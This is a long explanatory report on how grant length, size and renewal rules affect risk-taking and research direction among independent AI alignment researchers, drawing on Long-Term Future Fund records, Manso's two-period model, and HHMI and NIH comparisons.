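# How Grant Design Affects Risk-Taking and Direction in Independent Alignment Research

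## How independent alignment research is paid for

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems safe and faithful to what people intend. Some open up a trained model to see how it arrives at its answers, some test whether a model will deceive the people overseeing it, and others prove theorems about how a very capable agent would behave. Many work for the companies that build the largest models. Others work in universities, in government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, in nonprofit laboratories, and sometimes on their own.

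Independent alignment researchers do not work for AI companies and set much of their own agenda. They have no product to sell and rarely have tenure, so they depend on grants. Each grant sets an amount, a duration, permitted uses and rules for renewal, and these terms may affect what a researcher is willing to try. Someone funded for six months, for example, has a reason to choose a project that will show results within five. There is a fair amount of evidence from biomedicine, but very little from alignment, on how strong that reason is and which grant terms lead researchers to try new lines of work instead of extending old ones.

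### Grant, fellowship or salary

The simplest arrangement is a grant to one person for some months. The researcher describes a project, and a funder pays a stipend without supervising the work closely. The best public record of such grants comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a main source of small grants to individuals in AI safety from 2017 to 2026. *April 2023*, one of the fund's payout reports (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists sixteen months of them. Most of the six-month research stipends fall between $15,000 and $70,000. The fund's managers commonly offered about 70% of what they expected the person to earn in industry. They reasoned that offering much less would push good people into company jobs, and that offering much more would attract people who wanted easy money with little supervision. The researcher has to use the stipend to pay for things an employer normally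 provides, such as health insurance and an office.

There is essentially no renewal rule, so researchers apply again and wait. In *Long-Term Future Fund ask us anything*, an online question session, a fund manager wrote that the fund had no systematic programme for securing grantees further money beyond renewal applications. Some researchers relied on repeated grants for years. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. Alexander Turner received about $30,000 in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022 before the managers approved a full-year stipend of $220,000 in 2023. Two-year grants exist but are rare.

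A fellowship is a fixed-term programme that pays a stipend and supplies mentors, colleagues and often computing. MATS, which pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers, was an eight-week programme when the LTFF gave it $316,000 in June 2022. PIBBSS, another research fellowship, is a better guide to the cost per fellow, because the LTFF gave it $100,000 in March 2023 to host six more fellows, or about $17,000 each. Fellows who want to carry on after the programme ends must win an extension or find another funder. In 2023 the LTFF sometimes funded them, paying $24,000 for a three-month MATS extension and $32,000 for a four-month one.

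The remaining route is institutional funding, in which a funder gives money to an organisation that pays researchers a salary and sets their work. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of this kind in the field. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has a three-year renewal of $68 million, more than double what the foundation gave it over the previous four years. The largest single award, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. *Announcing our $160M grant from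 Coefficient Giving* reports that the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

At the other end of the scale, the LTFF gave Leap Laboratories, a start-up that studies the internal workings of models, $195,000 for its first year. In either case the organisation negotiates the renewal, and the employee simply receives a monthly salary unless a renewal fails. In *Long-Term Future Fund ask us anything*, one participant pointed out that organisations have too few openings to hire everyone who wants to help, and that entry-level jobs in AI safety are very competitive.

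### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking project that is now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. When the fund started, few others made grants in AI safety. Over nine years it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Resolution's single award is more than four times the LTFF's nine-year total. The LTFF's remit was the long-term future of humanity, so besides alignment it funded pandemic research, a forecasting website, tuition fees and community meetups, though in its last few years most of its money went to work on AI risk.

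Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it went from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million. Its managers accepted 50.0% of the applications they considered in full, or 37.4% including those they rejected at a first look. The median applicant heard back in 29 days, but the mean across the fund's whole history was 54 days, and Bergal admitted that a small number of applicants had waited a very long time.

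The LTFF then ran short of money. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of its funding in 2022, and at the end of that year the total available for long-term causes fell. The managers raised their bar so far that, by their own scoring, 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022 would have missed it. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, roughly a month's spending, and the managers had put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants that still cleared the higher bar. Zhang and colleagues count 141 grants worth $5.36 million over the eleven months to March 2024, with an acceptance rate of 19.3% when first-look rejections are included.

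An applicant's chances roughly halved. Some of the drop may reflect a larger and different pool, since applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, but much of it was clearly due to the fund's own income. The managers funded fewer people but kept the average grant about the same, at about $37,000 in the earlier period and $38,000 in the later one.

The LTFF's managers closed the fund in August 2026. Its outgoing lead gives three reasons in the announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, but cautions that the other managers may see parts of it differently. First, other funders now make many AI safety grants, which they did not do in 2017. Second, the managers had other work that they thought more valuable; one of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started his own funding platform. Third, the LTFF had relied on people who spent most of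 their week doing research or running organisations, but making a steady stream of small grants requires full-time staff. The outgoing lead doubts, however, that full-time grantmakers can keep the depth of judgement needed to back ideas that others overlook.

The remaining reason is that a charity paying a private person has to satisfy itself that the person's work counts as charitable, which a registered nonprofit has already established. Grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics were among those the outgoing lead most wanted to make, but they took up a disproportionate amount of time and exposed CEA to disproportionate legal risk. Over the years the lead came to choose grants with the charity's constraints in mind. This is one person's account, and the lead also calls the decision a matter of preference and expects the successor fund to keep making such grants while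 CEA works on the friction. But the burden exists whatever the quality of the research, and it falls hardest on small grants, because a $20,000 stipend takes almost as much paperwork as a grant ten times the size.

About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept control of roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and gave the other $0.9 million or so to the successor fund.

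### Who pays individuals now

An independent researcher looking for money in December 2026 has these main options:

- The Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor at EA Funds, takes applications at any time from individuals and new organisations, usually for less than $150,000, because its staff think that the field is short of organisations and that small first grants help new ones get started.
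- Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors split the cost of projects they jointly favour, is open to individuals and has decided its first round, in which Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million.
- The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some former LTFF managers planned to go on making grants part-time, joined that round with about $2 million.
- Manifund gives chosen individuals pools of money to direct towards projects on its site, according to *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders from spring 2026.
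- Grantmaking.ai, a newer site, lets researchers post a project where many donors can read it and fund it.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, accepts charities, companies and projects with a charity as sponsor, so a lone researcher needs a sponsor first.
- FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, offers grants to academics and independent researchers, but its page *Grantmaking* restricts them to people whom established experts nominate, and the four grants it lists all went to people at universities.
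- The Foresight Institute offers money, office space and computing in San Francisco and Berlin to people who will work there in person, although the latest call, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, closed on 31 October.
- Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download, under Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), which helps with experiments and does nothing for the rent.
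- UK AISI, the British institute, runs the £27 million Alignment Project, whose first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and ended in 60 grants.

Researchers without a host institution or a nomination can apply to only a handful of funders, most of which get their money from a few wealthy donors. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two of these donors have large financial stakes in AI: Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money Coefficient Giving distributes. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies would also affect the funding of independent researchers who have never worked for one.

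### Exploration, risk, novelty and direction

Arguments about funding use several words as if they meant the same thing, and much of the disagreement goes away once they come apart.

Exploratory research tries an untested question or method. It is less likely to succeed than the known alternative, but its results help researchers decide what to do next. Smith's stipends ended up supporting a good example, the use of sparse autoencoders on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's internal signals as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can recognise what each item means. Hardly anyone had tried this on language models. It might have produced meaningless items, but that result would also have been useful to other researchers.

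Incremental research extends a method or question already known to yield results. In March 2023 the LTFF gave $167,480 to a team of four to build on a published technique for finding a signal inside a model that tracks whether a statement is true. The original technique relied on the condition that the probabilities the model gives to a statement and to its negation should add up to one. Among other things, the team proposed looking at two statements at a time to get more conditions of this kind. Thomas Larsen, who assessed the grant, thought the ideas were reasonable to try, though not amazing.

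Risk is the spread of a project's possible outcomes, including the chance that it fails. A project certain to produce a result worth 10 has the same average value as one with a one-in-ten chance of producing a result worth 100 and otherwise nothing, but only the second is risky. Vanessa Kosoy's work on a mathematical theory of learning agents, which the LTFF supported with $100,000 over two years, is towards the risky end. It could clear up basic confusions about how machine intelligence works or remain something that few other people can use. Habryka, who recommended the grant, had found nobody else who could explain the work to him fairly straightforwardly.

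Novelty is how far a project departs from earlier work, and a novel project need not be risky. The LTFF once gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent processors for a new benchmark. It tested whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks, where people can check the answers, still follow them on hard tasks, where people cannot. They mostly did not; the models that score responses tended to favour replies resembling ordinary internet text. The benchmark was new, but the experiment was cheap and either result would have been useful. Familiar but risky projects are just as common. In January 2023 the fund gave $30,000 for eighteen months of study and research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Alignment theorists had already been stuck on that problem for years, so the work could easily have produced nothing.

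Direction is the question a researcher pursues and the approach they take to it. Smith's direction changed twice in about two years. The January 2022 stipend was for software to help alignment researchers write and get feedback, and the September 2022 stipend was for studying how rewards in training shape a model's values. Smith's work on autoencoders came after that. Funders can also influence researchers' direction. In 2024 the LTFF's managers raised their bar for funding work on the inner mechanisms of models, partly to encourage other lines of research.

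These distinctions matter because studies of science funding tend to measure novelty, which can be counted from keywords or citations, and then draw conclusions about risk.

There are four competing views on how to fund this work well. The first is that researchers need long grants from funders who will not withdraw support because early work failed. The second is that small, quick grants to individuals are the way to find people and ideas that larger funders miss. Supporters of fellowships and organisations argue that mentors, colleagues and a steady salary do more for a researcher's ideas than money alone. Some critics focus instead on how funders choose proposals. They argue that reviewers avoid unusual ones, and that funders should choose among those good enough to fund at random or by some other rule.

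## The case for long grants that tolerate failure

People who favour long grants argue that an untried method usually fails at first, and that when it does work, most of the benefit comes later, once the researcher has learnt to use it and can build on it. A researcher whose support stops at the first failure takes on all of the early risk and may not be around for the benefit, so it makes sense to stick with methods that already work, even where the untried one would have produced more on average. A funder who wants exploratory research should therefore promise support for long enough to cover the early failures, and keep the promise when they happen.

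Each step of this argument is open to doubt. Some untried ideas prove useful within a week. Some researchers would explore whatever the terms of their grant, and others would do very little if nothing depended on their results.

### Manso's two-period model

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) presents the argument as a small mathematical model. Manso had company managers in mind, but the model fits grants well enough. Someone works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. Everyone knows the known method's chance of success but not the untried method's, so trying the latter produces information as well as a result. Manso assumes that the untried method looks worse than the known one at first but better after one success.

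The best way to explore is then to try the new method once, stay with it if it succeeds, and go back to the known method if it fails. The known method succeeds with probability p. The untried method succeeds with probability q on the first attempt and probability s after one success. Exploring produces at least as many successes on average as using the known method twice whenever q is at least p / (1 + s − p). Because q is below p, the researcher expects fewer successes in the first period, but learns which method to use in the second.

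Suppose the known method succeeds half the time, and an untried one is equally likely to work four times in five or never to work at all. The untried method then has a 0.4 chance of success at first, which rises to 0.8 after a success and drops to about 0.13 after a failure. If the funder pays for both periods, a researcher who starts with the untried method can expect 0.4 successes in the first. In the second, they can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from the cases where the method worked, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 from the cases where it didn't and they went back to the known method. The total is 1.02 expected successes, against 1.00 for using the known method twice.

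If the funder instead withdraws after a first failure, exploring loses the 0.30 and yields 0.72. The known method also loses value because it fails half the time, but it still yields 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The methods have not changed, so the renewal rule alone reversed the choice.

A funder can produce the same reversal without punishing anyone. This can happen when renewal depends on chance and not on the researcher's results, perhaps because the funder's own income is unpredictable.

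| What happens after the first period | Untried method first | Known method throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The funder pays again whatever the result | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| The funder pays again only after a success | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| The funder pays again on a coin toss | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| The funder does not pay again | 0.40 | 0.50 |

When renewal is equally likely after a success and after a failure, the untried method is the better choice only if the probability of renewal is above 83%. Tolerance for failure is therefore distinct from length of support, and a researcher needs a fair amount of both.

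With p at 0.5 and s at 0.8, the untried method is worth trying if its chance of success on the first attempt is at least 38.5% when the funder guarantees both periods, or at least 41.7% when a first failure ends support. These thresholds are deliberately close, and the funding rule changes the decision only for ideas between them. An idea with a 10% chance is not worth trying under either rule.

But the gap widens quickly with more periods. Manso points out that people should sacrifice more at the start when they have longer to use what they learn. If the example lasts five periods, and the method still either works four times in five or never, an idea needs a 23% chance of working on the first attempt to be worth trying with all five periods guaranteed. It needs a 36% chance if a failure in the first period cancels the other four. Many more ideas fall between these thresholds than in the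 shorter example, and they are the sort people usually mean when they complain that science has become timid.

### What this means for a six-month grant

Six months was a common length for an LTFF stipend, so the example treats it as one period. The researcher has to write the next application in month five. By then, someone who extended a known method has a 50% chance of having a result to report, and someone who tried a new one has a 40% chance. The LTFF had no rule against renewing people whose projects had failed, but they had to apply again, and by early 2024 its managers were rejecting about four in five applications. Returning grantees presumably had better odds than that, but in the example they would need odds above 83%, and would need to know it, for the new method to be the better choice.

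Counting successes also understates the pressure. A lone researcher who loses a grant loses the rent money too.

A twelve-month grant would cover both periods and bring the figures back to 1.02 against 1.00, even if the funder made no promise to tolerate failure. But a six-month grant can sometimes give the same protection. If the first test of a new idea takes six weeks, the researcher has plenty of time to return to something reliable before the next application is due. Joshua Clymer's cheap benchmark was that kind of project. The case for long grants is strongest where the first real test would take most of a six-month grant or longer, as in theoretical work like Vanessa Kosoy's, or where a researcher must spend months building tools before running any experiments.

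A funder can also tolerate failure without promising to in writing. Manso notes that reputation can stand in for a formal long-term contract. The LTFF paid Logan Smith through two changes of direction, and other researchers could have taken this as a sign that the managers did not insist on early results. But this works only if people believe that failure will be tolerated. Manso describes a Bank of America team assigned to test new services in 25 branches, with a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

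### Rewards, threats and feedback

So far, the researcher's only aim has been to succeed as often as possible. Manso mainly asks what a funder should do when the researcher's interests differ from the funder's. They can differ because exploring may be harder work than repeating a known method, and doing nothing is easier than both. The funder sees results but not effort, and sets a payment for each possible sequence of successes and failures.

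A funder who wants people to repeat a known method should reward each success as it comes. The best contract for getting them to explore an untried method pays nothing for a success in the first period. The known method is more likely to succeed early, with probability 0.5 against 0.4 in the example, so rewarding early success encourages people to play safe. Two successes in a row are a better sign that someone explored, because they happen with probability 0.32 on the untried method and 0.25 on the known one. The funder should therefore hold the reward back until the end. Under this contract, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

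Manso finds that paying for an early failure can make sense, but only when the new method is so likely to fail that failure is the better evidence of having tried it. In the example, two successes are better evidence, because exploring makes them 1.28 times as likely and a first failure only 1.2 times as likely, so late rewards cost less. For a grantmaker, that would mean steady support in the early years, then a generous renewal or a much larger grant for people whose work has held up, without treating a failed project as an achievement.

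Short contracts work as well as long ones when the funder only wants a known method repeated. They are worse for exploration, and sometimes cannot produce it at all. If a funder can pay only for this period's result, paying for success pushes people toward the known method, while paying for failure attracts people who do nothing, because doing nothing reliably leads to failure.

The theory gives no single answer on whether to threaten to end support, because the threat discourages both idleness and exploration. Manso shows that the better policy depends on whether people are more tempted to do nothing or to repeat a known method, which in turn depends on how much harder exploring is. A credible threat helps when exploring is comparatively easy or enjoyable, because the main danger is then that people do nothing. When exploring is hard, the main danger is that they stick to the known method,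 and the funder should keep supporting some people even when dropping them would look sensible at the time. A funder therefore needs to judge how hard its applicants find exploring before it chooses a renewal rule.

In *Designing Scientific Grants*, Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) note that some grantees may "take the money and run", because funders pay in advance and usually can't enforce how researchers use the money. They also give reasons to expect less of this than a simple model would predict. Scientists care about the answers and about their standing with colleagues, and some accept lower pay in exchange for freedom. The LTFF's grantees did accept less than industry pay. Following a model by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, the three economists argue that funders should let researchers choose their own questions in the early stages of a field, when nobody can tell which results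 will be valuable, and accept that some will go off in other directions. Much of alignment research is at that stage, so the argument applies to it.

Feedback gets less attention in arguments about grant length, but the model's case for exploring depends on it. Exploring is worthwhile only because the researcher can switch methods after a failure, which requires recognizing the failure. A researcher who can't recognize it and uses the untried method in both periods has 0.8 expected successes instead of 1.02. Independent researchers are unusually prone to this problem. A theorist working alone may spend two years on an approach that a well-informed colleague would have talked them out of in a month. A long grant without feedback could therefore produce worse results than a short one.

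*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, by Ederer and Manso, later tested the basic prediction in the laboratory. Participants could keep refining a known strategy or search for a better one. One group received a fixed wage, another a share of the profits from the whole session, and a third a share of the profits from the second half only, so early failures did not reduce their pay. The third group innovated more than the other two and also performed better. The experiment isolates the effect of payment terms more cleanly than any study of real grants has. But a laboratory session differs greatly from a research career, and the participants knew in advance when their results would start to count.

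### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The evidence advocates cite most comes from American biomedicine. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funds a few hundred scientists, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, funds most of the rest. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the two because their grant terms differ in much the way that Manso's model requires.

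HHMI funds people, who can change projects as they like. Its investigators told Azoulay and colleagues that the first review was fairly lax, with reviewers mostly checking that they had taken on new and uncertain work. The second review depended much more on results. Investigators who lose the appointment still get two years of funding to wind down. The NIH mostly funds projects through its standard grant, the R01, which requires a detailed proposal with defined outputs. Azoulay and colleagues describe its review cycles as short and its renewal policies as unforgiving of failure. The science blog Nintil puts the renewal rate at over 80% for HHMI and about 30% for an R01, and the median length of HHMI support at 16 years.

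HHMI chooses its investigators, so simply comparing them with other scientists would mostly measure how well it chooses. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They learned from HHMI administrators that the selection committee wanted people who had become independent of their mentors and could run a laboratory. They used this to build a statistical model of each scientist's chance of appointment, based on high-impact papers as senior author, past NIH funding, career age and similar factors. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI appointees, then compared how each group's output changed after the appointment date. This should remove the effect of any constant difference in ability between the groups.

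HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the weighted prize winners, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as papers that, adjusted for age, had fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their papers had newer keywords than those of the prize winners, their keywords changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

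Azoulay and colleagues rely heavily on the rise in flops, alongside hits, as evidence that scientists started taking bigger risks. They argue that a committee that merely picked brilliant people would raise the number of hits, but that it is harder to see why it would raise the number of flops. The figures support this argument less well than it seems. If total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. Someone who simply wrote more papers of the same kind would also have produced more flops. Hits grew much faster than output, which is clearer evidence of a change.

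The evidence on novelty is mixed. Nintil, whose long critique is the most careful one available, points out that the difference in keyword age is about 0.027 years, or ten days, and isn't statistically significant in one of the paper's more robust specifications. The evidence for a change in research direction looks more solid. Before any adjustment, the overlap between a scientist's earlier and later keywords was about 18% lower for HHMI investigators than for the prize winners.

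### Was it the terms?

The obvious objection is that HHMI may have chosen scientists who would have done better anyway. Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists already had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers, on average, as the prize winners. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65. The most successful of the 393 prize winners finished with 38 such papers, and the most successful of the 73 HHMI investigators with 144. Nintil doubts that any weighting can make up for differences this large. HHMI interviewed its candidates, but the statistical model uses only their records and explains about 16% of the variation in who got chosen. Nintil also suspects that some of the prize winners were lucky early on and then fell back to their normal level, which would make the HHMI group look as if it had improved by comparison.

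Azoulay and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that the committee was good at spotting scientists who were about to branch out. They reply that the two groups matched well beforehand on the novelty of their topics and the breadth of journals citing them, and that similar panels, often with the same members, chose the prize winners. They add that scientists had to be nominated for HHMI by their universities, so those already inclined to explore could not have selected themselves into the scheme. Nintil answers that universities know what HHMI likes and will nominate accordingly. Its most damaging point is that the paper contains another estimate of the increase in top-1% papers, 43%, which Azoulay and colleagues regard as less vulnerable to differences in trend that existed before the appointment. That effect is still large, and it is more believable than the headline number.

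Prestige could account for some of the effect. The HHMI title may attract citations, and it seems to attract people, since HHMI laboratories trained almost five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the comparison laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues think adventurous students and postdocs probably seek out HHMI laboratories, in which case part of the effect comes from who joins the team. Prestige is a poor explanation for the flops, however, because a famous name should bring a few weak papers enough citations to keep them from flopping.

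Nintil puts an HHMI appointment at around $1 million a year. HHMI investigators came to hold less NIH money than the prize winners, but the comparison still cannot separate the effect of a larger budget from the effect of freer terms. A similar NIH scheme, the Director's Pioneer Award, provides some evidence. It gives scientists about $700,000 a year for up to five years on the strength of a CV and a short research plan. Evaluators compared 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with similar R01 holders, HHMI investigators and the award's own losing finalists, and asked 94 experts to rate the resulting papers. The experts rated bottom-quartile Pioneer papers about as highly as top-quartile papers from the matched R01 holders. Yet ordinary R01 grants costing the same in total would have produced about twice as many papers, and usually more citations. The Pioneer scheme therefore suits a funder hoping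 for a handful of outstanding results better than one that wants the most published work for its money.

The awards did leave room for failure. Of 21 Pioneers the evaluators interviewed, six thought their project had failed and seven had changed it to something else.

The two schemes have also become more alike over time. Azoulay and colleagues describe the typical R01 as lasting three years, but they pooled grants from 1960 to 2002. According to Nintil, fewer than a tenth of R01s now run for three years or less, and the usual length is five years, compared with seven for HHMI. The remaining differences are mostly in the chance of renewal and the freedom to change course.

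For independent alignment researchers, the most important limit of the HHMI evidence is its elite sample. HHMI chose people who had already run a laboratory and published at least one paper in the top 5% by citations. Azoulay himself doubts that the model scales. Many independent alignment researchers are early in their careers and have little record to judge, and a funder who guarantees five years to people it can't yet assess will pay for a lot of unproductive years. It could instead lengthen the guarantee as a researcher's record grows. The LTFF went some way towards this when it gave Alexander Turner a full-year stipend after three years of smaller grants.

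A more radical alternative is to fund many people briefly and drop most of them. In a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), which Nintil discusses, this approach produces the most breakthroughs. Nintil objects that the model takes the supply of projects as given, whereas researchers choose what to propose based on what funders will support. Researchers who don't expect a funder to wait three years for results won't propose projects that need three years, and the funder never learns what it missed. Theory can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how many researchers have such ideas but don't propose them.

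### What scientists say they would do

In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and others started Fast Grants, an emergency programme that gave out more than $50 million for covid research. They later surveyed the scientists they had funded and reported in a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) that 78% would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. The founders concluded that the caution of modern science comes from its funders rather than its scientists.

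The answers are useful because the question held the amount of money constant and changed only its permitted uses, which the HHMI comparison could not do. Of the scientists surveyed, 81% said their research would become more ambitious and 62% said they would work outside their usual field, but only 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely. More of them wanted to change direction than to pursue ideas with longer odds.

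But it is easy to say that one would be bolder with more freedom, and few scientists would tell a sympathetic funder that they'd carry on as before. The respondents were also people Fast Grants had already selected, many of them at leading universities. The question did not mention grant duration, but economists have since asked American professors about it directly in a survey experiment.

There is some evidence on how far to discount such answers. In the same survey, 64% said that their covid work would not have happened without the grant, though the founders thought it quite possible that most would eventually have found the money elsewhere. The Pioneer evaluators followed the rejected applicants and found that about 80% went on to do at least part of the research they had proposed, using other grants or working without funding, and 24% did all of it. But those scientists had salaries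 and laboratories to fall back on, which independent researchers usually lack.

Collison acted on the answers anyway by helping to launch the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation in Palo Alto with $650 million in pledges. The institute gives scientists eight-year terms and, according to Fortune (2023), does not tie the money to a particular project.

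## The case for small, quick grants to individuals

A funder who promises a scientist eight years of support has to choose that scientist well. Supporters of small grants doubt that anyone can choose so well in a field as young as alignment. They would rather make many small grants, reply quickly and let anyone apply. They accept that most of the projects will produce little, because a few may be worth more than the whole program cost.

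Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, set out this reasoning when EA Funds launched the fund in August 2026. Lundin expects most of its grants to return little or nothing, and an occasional large success to make up for them. The fund usually gives between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, and Lundin thinks a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs. Many institutional funders work at a scale where it is rarely practical to assess grants that small.

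The case for small grants depends on how much extra money improves a project's chance of success. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for forty grants of $25,000 or seven of about $143,000. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of producing something important, whatever its size, and that the projects succeed or fail independently. The forty small grants then have an 87% chance of producing at least one important result, and the seven large ones have a 30% chance. The large grants match the small ones only if the extra money raises each project's chance to about 25%. It probably won't for someone testing an idea on a laptop, but it easily could for a team that has to hire engineers.

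Lundin also argues for open applications. Many funders decide what ought to exist and then look for someone to build it, which only works for ideas they have already had. Lundin expects a good share of the fund's best grants to be ones "we wouldn't have known to solicit". The LTFF's outgoing lead similarly hopes, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, to preserve a well-known place where people can apply at any time without an introduction. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has judged applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, expects people who are about to grow rich from shares in AI companies to give, by default, to safe and obvious recipients or to cautious intermediaries that all make the same mistakes, and to miss small and odd projects.

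Speed matters because applicants have bills to pay. Lundin points out that people who can't get money in time may have to settle for a PhD or a secure job that does less good. The fund has not yet committed to a response time, though, and Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says the charity evaluator has not assessed the fund.

### Why alignment might suit people working alone

John Wentworth quit a job as a data scientist in 2018 and has done alignment research on grants since late 2019. In making the case for independence, Wentworth argues that the field lacks not only answers but an agreed way of describing the problem, so finding a better description is a large part of the work. Someone who joins an organisation or a supervisor's group usually takes on an existing description, while an independent researcher can start from a different one. Wentworth advises newcomers to use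 whatever knowledge they have that others in the field lack. His own work draws on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

Working this way is slow, because independent researchers have no shared framework and must explain their assumptions from the beginning to both funders and colleagues. Some readers of Wentworth's argument replied that good supervision speeds everything up, and that alignment researchers should turn their questions into ordinary technical problems that many people can work on. Wentworth was also writing for people with roughly graduate-level technical skills. His argument is a good reason to fund some of them to work alone, but a weak reason to fund beginners to do so, and it matters less for experimental work, where the methods are more settled.

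It does put funders in the awkward position of judging descriptions of the problem that they don't share. Wentworth once discussed this with Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, who assesses grant applications. They expected to rank applications very differently but to agree on which ones deserved money, because each would support a project that made sense on some plausible view of the problem, even a view they thought wrong. Wentworth said this generous rule made sense because money was abundant at the time.

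### What a small grant pays and what it costs to get

Most applicants ask for three to twelve months' pay. The LTFF's rule of thumb was 70% of industry pay, so a fund manager estimated what the applicant could earn for similar work in the same location. The manager usually approved requests close to 70% of that estimate and considered changing the others, but was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

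The discount is larger than it looks. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, estimated that self-employed people need 20% to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Someone who could earn $150,000 in industry would therefore need $180,000 to $210,000 to be equally well off self-employed, and the rule gives them $105,000, or 50% to 58% of that. A researcher has to value freedom quite highly to accept this, which may be a useful filter, but it also excludes people with children or debts.

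Applying takes little time by academic standards. Wentworth spent about a day on each LTFF application and usually heard back in about a month. But he had done a good deal of unpaid work first, and he told newcomers to read the existing research, decide what they thought the main obstacles were and publish their reasoning before applying. He guessed that this would take a few months for someone with his own background. So getting a first grant takes an unknown researcher far more effort than getting a fifth takes a known one.

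Open applications also take up funders' time, because they have to read everything. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs an open programme of this kind, and its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme received 654 applications and funded 42. It turned down some good ideas only because its evaluators couldn't look into them deeply enough to feel comfortable. Mowshowitz describes more than 200 applications in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, after a first filter. The fund asks its evaluators for about 30 hours, or about nine minutes an application. Mowshowitz spent much longer and still felt short of time. An evaluator with nine minutes will probably lean on reputation, which removes much of the reason for taking open applications.

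### Paying before the round decides

A careful review takes months, and applicants may not be able to wait that long. Lightcone Commons runs a funding round every three months and closes applications two months before it announces decisions. Someone who missed its August 2026 deadline by a day had to wait until about 22 January 2027 for an answer.

The platform deals with this by letting funders appoint direct grantors, who can make grants immediately from a budget, using their own judgement. If a researcher asks for $40,000, a direct grantor might send $10,000 the following week. The evaluators still consider the whole application in the next round. If they award the full $40,000, the researcher gets the remaining $30,000 and the other $10,000 reimburses the grantor's budget. If they award nothing, the researcher keeps the $10,000 and the grantor's budget is not reimbursed.

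| The round awards | Researcher gets after the round | Researcher's total | Grantor's budget, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | Unchanged |
| $6,000 | Nothing | $10,000 | $4,000 lower |
| Nothing | Nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 lower |

The advance gives a successful researcher part of the same total several months earlier, which can mean the difference between carrying on and taking a job. It also guarantees a minimum payment, so a researcher can turn down other work and start a new project before the evaluators have agreed to it. Lightcone Commons limited direct grants in its first round, but it aims to eventually pay most successful applicants at least part of their money within two weeks.

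The design comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls these advances speculation grants. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 grantors with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, all from Jaan Tallinn. They can approve a grant within a week, though the fund promises no date. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was an early recruit. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), he wrote that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charitable organisations however he saw fit.

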